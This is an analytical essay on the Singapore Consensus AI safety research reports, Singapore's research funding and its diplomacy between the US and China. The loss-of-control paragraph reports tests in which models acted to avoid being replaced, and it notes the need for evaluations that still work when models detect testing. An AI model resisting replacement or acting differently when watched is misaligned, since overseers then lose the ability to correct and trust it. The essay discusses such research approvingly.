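The first meeting took place on 26 April 2025, with more than 100 participants from 11 countries. Eight researchers planned it, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Xue Lan of Tsinghua University in Beijing. According to *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), the planners wrote a draft beforehand by combining existing research agendas. Their main source was the International AI Safety Report, an evidence review chaired by Bengio and backed by 33 governments. They also drew on agendas from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Britain's safety institute. Participants then commented in writing and in person over several rounds.

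The second meeting, on 18 and 19 May 2026, drew people from 13 countries and led to a new edition in July with more than 100 contributors. The 14-member steering committee included all eight original planners. Contributors included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, and from Alibaba, ByteDance, Ant Group and Huawei. The British, Japanese and South Korean safety institutes and the EU AI Office also took part. The US government's centre seems to be missing from the contributor lists of both editions, a significant gap because it is Washington's main point of contact with frontier developers on testing.

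The word "consensus" can suggest more than the contributors agreed to. Contributors to the 2025 edition took part as individuals, so an OpenAI employee's name on the list does not commit OpenAI to anything. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) report strong agreement about which problems deserve research, but acknowledge that not all contributors agree on how to rank them, and a funder with a limited budget would need that ranking. The Singapore government's page on *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists demonstrating "substantial consensus" as one aim of the first report. Agreement among invited participants is weaker evidence about the whole field when the organisers set out to show that agreement exists.

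### What the reports recommend

Both editions cover technical research on general-purpose AI and leave out policy research. The 2025 edition divides the subject into three areas: assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after deployment. The 2026 edition adds a fourth, societal resilience, previously a subsection of the control area. The new area covers ways to limit the damage when prevention fails, such as patching software faster, screening orders for synthetic DNA and sharing reports of serious incidents. Bengio and colleagues made the change because misuse and malfunctions had increased over the year.

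The other main addition is a companion report on managing AI agents, with ten principles:

- **Design:** least privilege (an agent gets only the access it needs), traceable identity and auditability
- **Testing and deployment:** validated deployment, resilience to attack, and stability when many agents interact
- **Operation:** assurance while the agent runs, interruptibility (people can stop it), legibility and human oversight

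Companies already have tools for some of the principles, but the behaviour of many agents together is still a research problem.

Several of the main report's priorities concern loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside human control with no clear way to regain it. Bengio and colleagues judge current systems incapable of this, but cite tests in which models used limited versions of the relevant abilities, for example to avoid being replaced. They want evaluations that still work when a model can tell it is being tested, clear red lines for dangerous abilities, and ways to check the AI systems that developers now use to supervise other AI systems.

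The meetings' stated purpose is to increase public and private investment in safety research so that it keeps pace with AI capabilities. IMDA's *International Scientific Exchange 2026* uses similar language and mentions alignment research. It is therefore fair to ask how far Singapore's own spending follows this advice.

### Singapore's priorities at home

The table matches some priorities from the 2026 edition with the closest publicly known work in Singapore.

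| Priority | Closest known work in Singapore |
|---|---|
| Evaluations that work when a model detects them | None known |
| Red lines for abilities that undermine human control | None known |
| Checking AI that supervises other AI | Study with Canada of AI graders in different languages |
| Monitoring agents and intervening as they run | VISTA, up to S$1.2 million |
| Formal verification | AI for Program Reasoning, S$10 million |
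| Removing dangerous knowledge from open models | Removing personal data from models, S$2.6 million |
| Safety tests in many languages | Joint tests in ten languages |

The projects match the Consensus well on languages and software verification but poorly on loss of control. Some of the matches are loose. For instance, the project on removing personal data might produce methods that can also remove dangerous knowledge, but its purpose is privacy. The driverless-car competition falls outside the Consensus because the 2026 edition excludes narrow systems.

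The safety institute's tests have a similar emphasis. The recent work presented on its web page for *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* is largely about data leaks. In one exercise, participants from 14 countries across Asia-Pacific tried to make AI applications leak data in English and regional languages, and found that protection was inconsistent. This is relevant to the companion report's principles for agents, but has little bearing on loss of control.

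Most of these grants were awarded before the 2026 edition, so they cannot be a response to it. A fairer test will be what the new centres for responsible AI study once they open. If none of them works on loss of control, Singapore will have asked other funders to fund research that it does not itself support.

There seems to be no public record that the NRF paid for the meetings, and neither edition lists anyone from the NRF as a contributor. IMDA supplied four of the seven members of the 2026 secretariat. The NRF's connection is indirect. Staff of AI Singapore and academics at universities that receive NRF grants contributed to both editions.

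### The claims of influence

Max Tegmark of MIT, one of the eight original planners, thinks the first meeting corrected a false impression from the Paris AI summit of February 2025 that people disagreed about AI safety. He told Euronews (2025) that Singapore had been "clever" to point out that agreement existed.

Singapore also has good reason to want the countries that build advanced AI to talk to each other. It is unlikely to build frontier models itself, but will be affected by them. Teo (2026), in *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange*, described the danger of depending on systems that a country neither controls nor can fully inspect, and argued that small countries can influence international norms if they act together. Singapore would benefit from safer models whichever country built them, which makes it a credible host for these talks but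 doesn't show that hosting them works.

A related argument is that larger powers can trust small states as honest brokers because small states are not competing for the lead. *The Strategic Use of Artificial Intelligence by Small States* (2025), a commentary by Pong Soon Wu from RSIS, a Singaporean school of international studies, applies this argument to Singapore and the Nordic countries. Pong points out that Singapore hosts both American and Chinese technology companies and has avoided taking sides between them. He cites the Consensus, AI Verify and a handbook on AI for small states, written with Rwanda, as signs of Singapore's role in setting norms. These examples show that Singapore is active, but Pong would also need cases of other countries adopting the norms to show that it has influence.

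The best example of Singapore's influence abroad comes from Southeast Asia. In *Governing intelligence*, Allen, Loo and Luna Campoverde (2025) see that influence in the 2024 guide to AI governance and ethics from ASEAN, the region's intergovernmental body. Citing a 2024 case study by Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh, they also say Singapore has promoted itself as a leader in responsible AI through strategies that include national plans and research hubs. But they consider it "an open question" whether Singapore's approach would work in larger countries with different regulatory cultures.

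Outside observers' descriptions of Singapore suggest that its approach to AI governance might not work as well elsewhere. The country has no general AI law, but its government can legislate quickly when it sees a threat. Companies therefore have a reason to follow voluntary guidance, because ignoring it could lead to binding rules. The same guidance would carry less weight in countries where legislation takes years and may fail. Singapore is also small, prefers to make decisions by consensus and has a public that is fairly optimistic about AI. Other countries can still use a testing tool or a list of research priorities from Singapore, since these transfer more easily than a style of government.

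Malaysia also plays a leading role in the region. At an international panel, its digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, described a separate ASEAN AI Safety Network and stressed the need for lasting regional institutions and agencies with enforcement powers, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*. His emphasis differs from Singapore's voluntary approach. Digital Watch also reports that at the same session, the former American diplomat Eileen Donahoe named the Consensus as an example of what countries without frontier AI can contribute.

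### Has anyone acted on the reports?

The most direct evidence of influence abroad is one sentence in Teo's speech, in which Teo welcomed "offers of funding" for research projects that the Consensus had prioritised. Teo did not name the funders or the amounts, and none seems to have come forward since. The offers also may not lead to grants. If a funder announces a programme based on the Consensus, that would be the clearest success so far.

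Influence will be difficult to trace from similarities alone. The 2025 edition drew on the research agendas of leading developers and the British institute, so these bodies were already interested in many of its priorities. Britain's Alignment Project funds research of the kind the reports recommend, but the British agenda came first. The companion report has the same problem because it collected practices that agent developers already used. A company that follows the ten principles may simply be continuing practices it described for the report. Better evidence would be a call for proposals that cites the Consensus, or a developer's explanation of a new test that refers to it.

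The 2026 edition does not suggest that the first one had much effect on overall investment. Bengio and colleagues write that spending on AI capabilities continues to outpace safety efforts, and that developers could have prevented some recent incidents with existing methods but lacked strong enough incentives. A research agenda cannot fix that lack of incentives. Still, one year is a short time to redirect research money, and safety spending might have been lower without the meetings.

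Governments have also done little that can be traced to the reports. Singapore is launching a scheme to accredit independent AI testers, which fits the call in both editions for more third-party evaluation, though Teo presented it as a way to help companies choose a tester. The UN Development Programme is working with IMDA and the Singapore AI Safety Hub to connect the discussions with the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which could bring the recommendations to more governments.

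### How independent are the assessors?

Many of the people who praise Singapore's role helped to create it. Tegmark sat on the committees for both editions, and in the second he represents the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. That institute and Concordia AI supplied three of the seven writing coordinators in 2026, including one of the three lead writers. They also filled the three secretariat places that IMDA did not fill. One went to Jonathan Lee, who co-wrote Concordia AI's favourable 2025 survey.

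*Strengthening global AI safety*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, calls the Consensus "a powerful tool" for governments and developers. IMDA officials wrote the article, so its publication by the OECD is not an outside endorsement. Miro Plueckebaum, who runs the Singapore AI Safety Hub and contributed to both editions of the Consensus, presented Singapore as a convenor and testbed in The Business Times in September 2026.

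The academic assessments are more detached, but they also come from Singapore. Pong is a doctoral student at Nanyang Technological University, which hosts the Digital Trust Centre, and Allen and colleagues work at Singapore Management University. Some of the foreign research bodies that might provide an outside view have also taken part. The 2026 contributors include Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution in Washington and Supheakmungkol Sarin of AI Safety Asia.

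Several favourable opinions from people who worked on the same report should not count as several independent findings. Those opinions may still be right. Participants know first-hand what happened, and AI safety is a small field in which most experts have met. Allen and colleagues also raise doubts about their own country's model. Donahoe is a better source because she appears in neither contributor list, but she was making a remark on a panel rather than presenting an evaluation.

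### Neutrality between the US and China

Pong made the honest-broker argument in July 2025. Since then, both powers have asked Singapore to join groups they lead, and Singapore has responded differently to each.

The American group Pax Silica is mainly concerned with economic security and the supply of technologies such as AI. On 12 December 2025, a senior Singaporean official signed its declaration in Washington, alongside Australia, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Britain and the US. MDDI (2025) stressed that the declaration was non-binding. Singapore was then the only Southeast Asian country in the group. An analyst told Fortune (2025) that the first members were countries able to provide long-term control and security across the AI industry.

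China's group is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to the Shanghai government's *Agreement signed to establish World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). Singapore has an invitation but was not among the founders. On 9 September MDDI (2026) told parliament it would consider the invitation alongside its other dealings with China and other international initiatives. MDDI seems to have announced no decision since.

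Singapore appears to have moved closer to the US, but Pax Silica involved signing a non-binding text, while WAICO is a permanent organisation with a council and a secretariat. MDDI discouraged direct comparisons between the groups and pointed to regular talks with the US and Chinese governments. Academics interviewed for Eco-Business' *China-led AI bloc could narrow digital divide, expand global influence* disagreed about how WAICO might extend China's influence and intensify its rivalry with Pax Silica, so caution is understandable. Singapore could also take a middle course and seek observer status, which WAICO's council may grant to non-members, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026).

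Chinese participation in the May 2026 meeting seems to have broadened, even though Singapore had signed the American Pax Silica declaration five months earlier. The Chinese contributors in 2025 came mostly from universities and research institutes, while the 2026 list adds several of China's largest technology companies. Two more researchers from Shanghai institutions also joined the steering committee. Chinese participation would probably have fallen if the declaration had badly damaged Singapore's standing in Beijing, and Singapore could evidently still bring both sides together.

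The US and Chinese governments do not need Singapore to talk to each other. At their Washington summit in September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping approved a formal dialogue on AI that their deputies had outlined in New York. *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile* (Yang, 2026) describes an American proposal for a channel to report serious AI incidents. For now the channel consists of an open line between the US treasury secretary and a Chinese vice-premier, with no standing body of technical experts. Singapore's meetings bring such experts together, so they could complement the channel even if Singapore has no part in the political negotiations.

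Singapore has also turned to the UN, where it does not have to choose a side. On 26 September its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the General Assembly that countries should explore options including a framework convention on AI safeguards, a broad treaty that sets principles and leaves details for later. *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Balakrishnan listed loss of control among the main risks and suggested an international body to set technical standards. His speech weakens Harjani's criticism that Singapore's diplomats avoid the subject of very advanced AI.

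That week Singapore joined more than 20 countries and the EU in a declaration led by Finland and Norway. It calls for binding international oversight of frontier models in place of self-regulation by companies. Singapore has no frontier developers, so binding rules would constrain other countries' companies far more than its own. Supporting the declaration while keeping its own testing framework voluntary is therefore less inconsistent than it looks.
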